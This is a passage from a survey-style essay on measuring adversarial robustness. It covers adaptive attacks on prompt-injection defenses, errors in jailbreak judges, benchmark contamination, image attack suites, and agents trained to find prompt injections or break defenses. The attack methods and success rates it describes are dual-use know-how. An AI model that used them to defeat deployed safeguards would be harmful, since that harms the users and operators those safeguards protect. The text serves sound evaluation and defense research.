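A rough estimate suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The static attack that did best against PIGuard succeeded on 24 of the 420 cases, compared with 108 without a defense. If the 24 successes were spread evenly over those 108 cases, and the 40 chosen cases resembled the 108, that attack would succeed on about 22% of the 40. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 20 of the 40, or 50%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about ±15 points, but its lower end, around 35%, is still above 22%. Running the static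 attacks on the same 40 cases would settle the question and take little work.

The small sample matters more for comparisons between defenses. MetaSecAlign's 25.0% and MELON's 30.0% differ by two cases out of 40. RETA's 7.5% is three cases, with an exact confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. He and colleagues also tested RETA themselves, and the history of image defenses is a good reason to wait for outside attacks before relying on the 7.5% figure.

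These highest rates may still be too low. AutoAttack counts a case as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. By that rule, the six adaptive attacks together would break at least as many cases as the best of them alone.

A defense with a low attack success rate can also make the agent less useful. PromptGuard stopped two of the static attacks completely, but under those attacks the agent finished the user's task less than 20% of the time, compared with 46% without a defense. AgentDojo records both attack success and task completion, and a table of attack success rates alone would not show this drop.

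The result from He and colleagues fits a broader pattern. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve published defenses, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### No agreed set of allowed changes

Researchers have not agreed on a set Δ of allowed changes for prompts. JailbreakBench accepts attack texts of any length, and AgentDojo limits where the attacker can write but not what they can write. Without a Δ, there is no exact robust accuracy to compare a score with, so the attack gap is undefined.

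A limit on the number of changed words wouldn't work for text as the 8/255 limit on pixel changes does for images, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Allowing every possible text gives a clear definition, but it may be a useless one, because for almost any answer that many models can give, there is probably some text that would produce it.

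### A judge that makes mistakes

Scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether an answer is harmful, and experts don't always agree, whereas a program can score an image classifier by comparing two labels. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, with about 95% agreement, and added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. They then compared six automatic judges with the majority label. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for simple text matching to 90.7% for Llama-3-70B, which they adopted. HarmBench's judge reached 78.3%.

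Such errors can distort a success rate a great deal. If the true rate is s, a judge that misses a share m of real successes and wrongly flags a share w of other answers will report

$$\text{measured rate}=s(1-m)+(1-s)\,w$$

The last column applies the measured error rates to a defense whose true attack success rate is 10%.

| Judge | Successes missed | Other answers wrongly flagged | Measured rate if the truth is 10% |
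|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 9.1% | 64.2% | 67% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12.7% | 26.8% | 33% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.5% | 11.6% | 20% |
| Llama Guard | 60.9% | 9.0% | 12% |

Llama Guard comes closest only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Distortions in practice are probably smaller, since plain refusals are easy to recognize and the test set included deliberately confusing examples. JailbreakBench's tables contain many rates of 0%, which would be very unlikely if its judge wrongly flagged 11.6% of refusals.

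Unlike an adversarial image, a reported jailbreak is evidence only if the judge correctly marked it as successful, so a measured success rate can be too high as well as too low. Designers can also tune to the judge. Chao and colleagues bar submitted attacks and defenses from using the benchmark's judge, and reserve the right to check attack texts by hand.

AgentDojo's code checks avoid most of this but can be too strict. One attacker goal requires two actions, and the agent often carried out only one. The code counted those cases as failed attacks, so the recorded success rate for that goal was 0%.

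### Models that may have trained on the prompts

Developers can use a public list of attack prompts to train their models. Chao and colleagues welcome this use and expect their collection to help make models safer. But once a model has been trained on those prompts, its resistance to them is no longer good evidence that it can resist attacks in general. Something similar may already have happened with one popular handwritten prompt in the collection. It worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna but for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the prompt because it was so well known.

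To address this problem, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) kept their attack prompts secret in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. In October 2026 they reported results for eight open models and eleven attacks, each applied to harmful requests in eleven categories. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, errors by the judge, and models failing to understand the altered request. Another is that a model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. That would be overfitting to a style of attack. Secrecy doesn't prevent it, because the attacks come from published work. The 264 underlying requests also come from a public practice set, so a model could have trained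 on them.

Keeping the prompts secret prevents developers from training on them directly, but the prompts are still fixed before anyone tests a defense. Maple and colleagues chose each attack's settings based on how well it worked against three models, one of which was also among the eight tested. A new defense that blocks these prompts has withstood attacks that nobody adapted to it.

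## Evaluations that are harder to tune against

Keeping the attacks secret is one way to make a robustness test harder to tune against. Researchers have also built stronger attack suites, programs that assemble a new attack for each defense, checks on the attacks themselves, and language-model agents that try to break defenses unaided. Most of these options reduce the attack gap but not overfitting to the test images.

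| Option | What it improves | Main cost | How a score could still be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fixed suite | attack gap | none, since most are faster than AutoAttack | the designer runs the suite during development |
| Search for an attack on each defense | attack gap, mainly on unusual designs | often several times AutoAttack's computing time | the defense needs an attack that the search doesn't cover |
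| Planted adversarial examples | detection of weak attacks | a new final layer for every test image | the planted examples are too easy to find |
| Outside experts | attack gap | scarce skilled work | nobody attacks the defense |
| Secret attacks | attack overfitting | outsiders can't check the score | the defense masks gradients in a general way |
| Certificates | attack gap, completely | lower accuracy, or no answer at all | the network fits the test images |
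| New test images | test-point overfitting | collecting and labeling | the attack gap carries over |

### Faster suites with slightly stronger attacks

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that, like AutoAttack, has no settings for the user to choose, but that adapts to its early results. It restarts PGD several times, each time from a new starting point made by shifting the image so that some class scores rise and others fall. Other attacks choose these shifts at random. On 11 models, the shifts that led to adversarial examples followed a pattern specific to each model, so Adaptive Auto Attack records which shifts work in the first round and favors similar ones later. It also stops attacking the images that seem hardest to break, dropping more of them at each restart, and uses the saved iterations on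 the others.

On 47 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average and at most 0.5. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes only the choice of target class. AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, but a lower-scoring class can be easier to reach if its score rises faster as the image changes. MALT ranks the classes by assuming the network is almost linear over the distances where adversarial examples occur, and then runs APGD. It beat AutoAttack on several robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and was more than five times as fast.

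Liu, Peng and Tang (2023), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice of attacks. Their program, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble E. It repeatedly adds the attack A, run for t iterations, that breaks the most additional images per iteration:

$$\max_{A,\,t}\ \frac{Q(E+\langle A,t\rangle)-Q(E)}{t}$$

Here Q is the share of images that the ensemble breaks. Adding an attack to an ensemble never raises Q by more than adding it to a smaller part of that ensemble would, because the larger ensemble may already break some of the same images. From this, Liu, Peng and Tang prove that the ensemble's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest rate possible for any ensemble from the same pool with the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble. Scionis and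 colleagues build their minimum-norm ensembles with a similar procedure.

They built one ensemble for L-infinity and one for L2, then ran them unchanged on 45 top RobustBench defenses. On 29 of these, they measured a robust accuracy below the lowest known figure, by a median of 0.04 points, or four images out of 10,000. The main exceptions were the five ImageNet models, where the drop was 0.2 to 1.4 points, and an L2 network by Rice and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%.

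They also built an ensemble specifically for the network by Rebuffi and colleagues that led the leaderboard at the time. They report that it lowered the network's robust accuracy to 46.3%, while their general ensemble lowered it only to 66.53%. If the lower figure is right, AutoAttack overstates that network's robust accuracy by at least 20 points. But the 46.3% is probably a mistake, because the special ensemble draws on the same pool of attacks as the general one, and RobustBench still listed 66.56% as the network's best-known robust accuracy in April 2026. Publishing the 2,000 or so additional adversarial images would show whether the lower figure is right.

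All three methods rely on gradients. AutoAE's L-infinity ensemble consists of APGD with two losses, FAB and MultiTargeted, totaling 633 iterations. It has no gradient-free attack like Square Attack, which rarely helps on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Leaving out such attacks makes a suite faster, but Square Attack is the component that exposed k-winners-take-all, and AutoAttack's automatic warning depends on it. A leaderboard that switched to one of these suites would get slightly tighter scores for most entries but could be easier to fool with an unusual defense.

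### Searching for an attack on each defense

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a search space from the components of adaptive attacks that experts had written by hand. Their program has almost the same name as the method by Liu, Cheng and colleagues.

1. Make copies of the network that are easier to attack, either by removing a layer or by applying BPDA to it. Attack each copy with APGD and keep the one that yields the most adversarial examples for the original network.
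2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss function on 100 images, using the earlier results to choose what to try next.
3. Keep the best quarter, test them on twice as many images, and repeat until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the remaining ones. Stop after three attacks.

Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defenses, adding BPDA to AutoAttack where a defense had steps with no usable gradient. The program lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did on ten of the defenses.

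| Defense | AutoAttack | Search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (4/255) | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Input transformations by Guo and colleagues (4/255) | 22.30% | 12.14% | – |
| Ranked network that also rotates images at random | 49.53% | 41.99% | – |

On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, by contrast, the search gained at most 0.08 points, and on one of them it did slightly worse than AutoAttack. All the attacks it found for these networks were variants of APGD. The table compares results for four of the five networks.

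| Network, by first author | AutoAttack | Yao and colleagues | Adaptive Auto Attack | AutoAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 62.80% | 62.79% | 62.70% | 62.79% |
| Wu | 60.04% | 60.01% | 59.98% | 60.00% |
| Zhang | 59.64% | 59.56% | 59.53% | 59.18% |
| Carmon | 59.53% | 59.51% | 59.42% | 59.38% |

With one exception, the figures in each row are within 0.15 points of each other. This supports the view that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as the strongest known attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

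The search and AutoAttack can agree even when both greatly overestimate robustness, as they did on the k-winners-take-all network. When each attack had at most three seconds per image, the usual limit, their scores differed by only 1.35 points. With 30 seconds, the search lowered robust accuracy by a further 46 points. It needed the extra time because the attacks that work on this network take many more computations than the usual limit allows.

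In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only part of the work, and their comparisons with handwritten attacks were mixed. The longer search did better than the attacks in the paper by Stutz and colleagues, which had left 31.6%. On another detector, it left 3.07%, while Tramèr and colleagues had reached zero.

To defeat this program, a defense would have to withstand every combination of the program's building blocks. That is harder than withstanding four fixed attacks, but the program is public, so a designer can test each version of a defense against it. New blocks are easy to add once someone has invented them.

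### Attacks tuned to well-known models

Attacks can also overfit to defenses, and Croce and colleagues feared this might already have happened with the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues. The gaps between the three best attacks on that network are 0.03 and 0.04 percentage points, or three and four images. An attack's inventor could gain that much by adjusting a step-size schedule until it suited this one network.

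The attack's result on that network is still valid, because an adversarial example counts no matter how someone found it. The problem arises when others use the attack on a new defense and assume it will work as well there.

As a sensible precaution, Liu, Peng and Tang built their ensembles on 5,000 training images and two older networks, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, then tested them mostly on stronger networks. The good results on those stronger networks show that the ensembles didn't depend on quirks of the two older ones. But the check doesn't cover defenses with unusual designs, where a fixed suite is most likely to fail.

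### Planting adversarial examples

When an attack fails, it is usually unclear whether an adversarial example existed for it to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test photograph, they change the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the attack on the changed network.

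1. Make many randomly altered copies of the photograph. Some lie well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the network up to its last layer, and save the features.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the photograph and the inner copies, and another label to the copies at the edge. Skip the photograph if no such layer separates them perfectly.
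4. Run the original attack on this new network. Every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, to see how hard the task was.

The attack's test score is the share of photographs on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. Only the last layer is new, so anything in the earlier layers that blocks gradients is still there. They also rescale the new layer to keep its outputs in the same range as the old ones, since very large or small outputs can themselves cause gradient masking.

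Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One of the 11 was for an adversarial training method by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. It scored 0.04, meaning its attack missed a known adversarial example on 96% of the photographs. The low score led Zimmermann's group to a bug in the evaluation code that let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

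A detector needs two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first version and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass the second version reliably. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' detector scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

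Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack moved away from whatever label the network predicted, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted test can't reveal this flaw because the changed network always starts with the right label. In the other, random changes found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so passing the test meant little.

An attack can also fail the test even when it greatly reduces robust accuracy. For a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, robust accuracy had been 32.32% under PGD and fell to 0.71% under AutoAttack's FAB. For this defense and three others, even the improved attack failed the test, and in two of the four cases that attack came from AutoAttack. A leaderboard could therefore use the test as a separate check on AutoAttack for each entry, including models that don't trigger the automatic warning.

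It is less clear whether the test would detect small errors. The improved attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 points for all 13 defenses, whereas AutoAttack's known gaps on the MeanSparse networks are 2 or 3 points. An attack that finds 95% of planted examples could still miss enough real ones to change a close ranking.

The evaluator also controls how hard the test is. Planting more examples makes it easier, and moving the new decision boundary closer to them makes it harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random changes. A team that wants to pass could ease the test too far, so the success rate of random changes should be reported with the score.

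*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) offers a less demanding check that monitors an ordinary attack while it runs. It divides failures into those caused by the shape of the loss, such as vanishing gradients, and those caused by the attack's own optimization. One indicator of the second kind is triggered when the attack passes through an adversarial example but doesn't return it. The PGD code in the four most used attack libraries had this bug, returning the last image it reached even if an earlier one had fooled the network. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and Pintor and colleagues warn that this spoils transfer tests, as it did for SODEF and several test-time defenses.

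These indicators are mainly useful for gradient attacks and can detect only known symptoms. The planted test works with any attack, but it requires a suitable last layer and much more computation.

### Open challenges, secret attacks and certificates

RobustBench's "best known" column can't become obsolete in the way a fixed suite can, but it improves only when someone submits a stronger result. Several of the results above never reached it. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed TRADES at 53.08%, although Liu, Cheng and colleagues had measured 53.01% in 2022. It also listed the network by Rebuffi and colleagues at 66.56%, although AutoAE's general ensemble had reduced it to 66.53%. These differences amount to only a few images, but a larger correction could go unrecorded in the same way.

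A benchmark could instead keep an attack secret and run it only on finished submissions. Designers then couldn't use it to choose between versions of a defense, which would remove the most likely cause of attack overfitting. Each published score would still reveal a little about the attack. Limiting the feedback, as the Ladder does for test images, would slow this down. But secrecy doesn't make an attack stronger. On a network with masked gradients, a secret version of PGD would miss most of the adversarial examples that a public version misses. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for bugs, unless the maintainers publish the adversarial images afterwards.

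If the maintainers replaced the suite every year or two, they wouldn't have to keep it secret permanently, but they would have to run each new suite on every entry to keep scores comparable. If each of the 98 CIFAR-10 defenses took as long as the mid-sized network that Croce and colleagues timed, running AutoAttack on all of them would take about 48 days on one GPU. A suite five or ten times faster would make regular reruns practical even for a small team.

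A certificate proves that no allowed change to an image will make the network misclassify it. Because the proof covers every allowed change, training a network to suit a particular verifier can't inflate its certified score in the way that tuning to an attack can. The score can still be too high for new photographs if the designers chose the network by its certified accuracy on the test images. RobustBench leaves certificates out because they are usually much looser than attack results, but listing a certified figure beside the best attack result would still be useful, since the network's exact robust accuracy lies between the two. That range would be narrow for a few networks and wide for the leading entries, for which researchers have proved little.

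### Agents that write their own attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do the expert's job of breaking defenses. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that break the defense. The strongest set of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defenses but only 37% of the real ones.

The exercises come from a self-study course that reimplements published defenses in short, clear code. To collect the benchmark's real defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025, preprint) searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable, varied defenses with public code. Most of that code still didn't run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations. Since the exercises also use real defense ideas, much of the difference between 87% and 37% probably comes from untidy research code. That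 is encouraging for leaderboards, because RobustBench's model zoo already provides most of its ranked networks in a uniform format.

Experts had already published attacks on some of the 51 defenses, so the models might have seen those attacks in training. Any such exposure seems to have helped little, since even giving an agent the paper that broke a defense did not significantly improve its success rate.

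Language models have improved a great deal since these results were published, so 37% is a poor guide to what agents can do today. In the preprint, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. In the version published a few months later, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% by itself, more than twice the 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, which it hadn't trained on, the agent found more successful attacks than the human participants had. It trained alongside the models defending against it, so each side had to keep up with the other's improvements. Wallace and colleagues used many different defending models so that the attacker wouldn't overfit to the quirks of one, a problem Croce and colleagues raised for image attacks.

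OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, which is like testing an adversarially trained image classifier with the attack used to train it. An attacker not used in training would give better evidence of robustness. Training GPT-Red also took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of that kind, so few others could build an equivalent.

### Would cheap adaptive testing end the trade-off?

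RobustBench uses a fixed suite because expert attacks are slow and hard to compare. A capable agent could make them faster and easier to compare. Maintainers could run the same agent on every defense with the same instructions and computing budget, which would standardize the procedure even though the resulting attacks would differ.

Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal attack gaps, however. In the study by Yao and colleagues, every defense faced the same search, but a time limit of a few seconds was enough for ordinary networks and far too short for k-winners-take-all. An agent might notice that the limit is too short and ask for more time, but the scores would then no longer reflect equal effort. That would be acceptable for a leaderboard, since its readers care about how robust a model is rather than how much effort went into attacking it.

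Adaptive results also vary more from run to run. Yao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points over three runs, compared with at most 0.02 for AutoAttack. Many neighboring entries on RobustBench differ by about 0.2 points, so a single adaptive run could easily reverse their order. Combining the adversarial images from every run would reduce this problem, because an additional run can't raise the score.

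Saving those images, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, would also remove much of the need for a repeatable attack. For a deterministic network, anyone can check that an image is within the budget and that the network misclassifies it, whether the image came from an agent, an expert or a lucky guess. This takes one forward pass per image, or a few minutes for a whole test set. The same check would have caught the bug in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

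Cheap adaptive testing could therefore largely remove the need to choose between comparable results and strong attacks, at least for deterministic image classifiers. Designers could still tune their defenses, because they would have the same agents and could publish whichever version was hardest for their own agent to break. This would help them less than tuning against AutoAttack does, because a strong agent can change its method when a defense blocks it. Maintainers could reduce the advantage further by testing with a newer agent than designers had during development, and by retesting old entries whenever a better agent appears.
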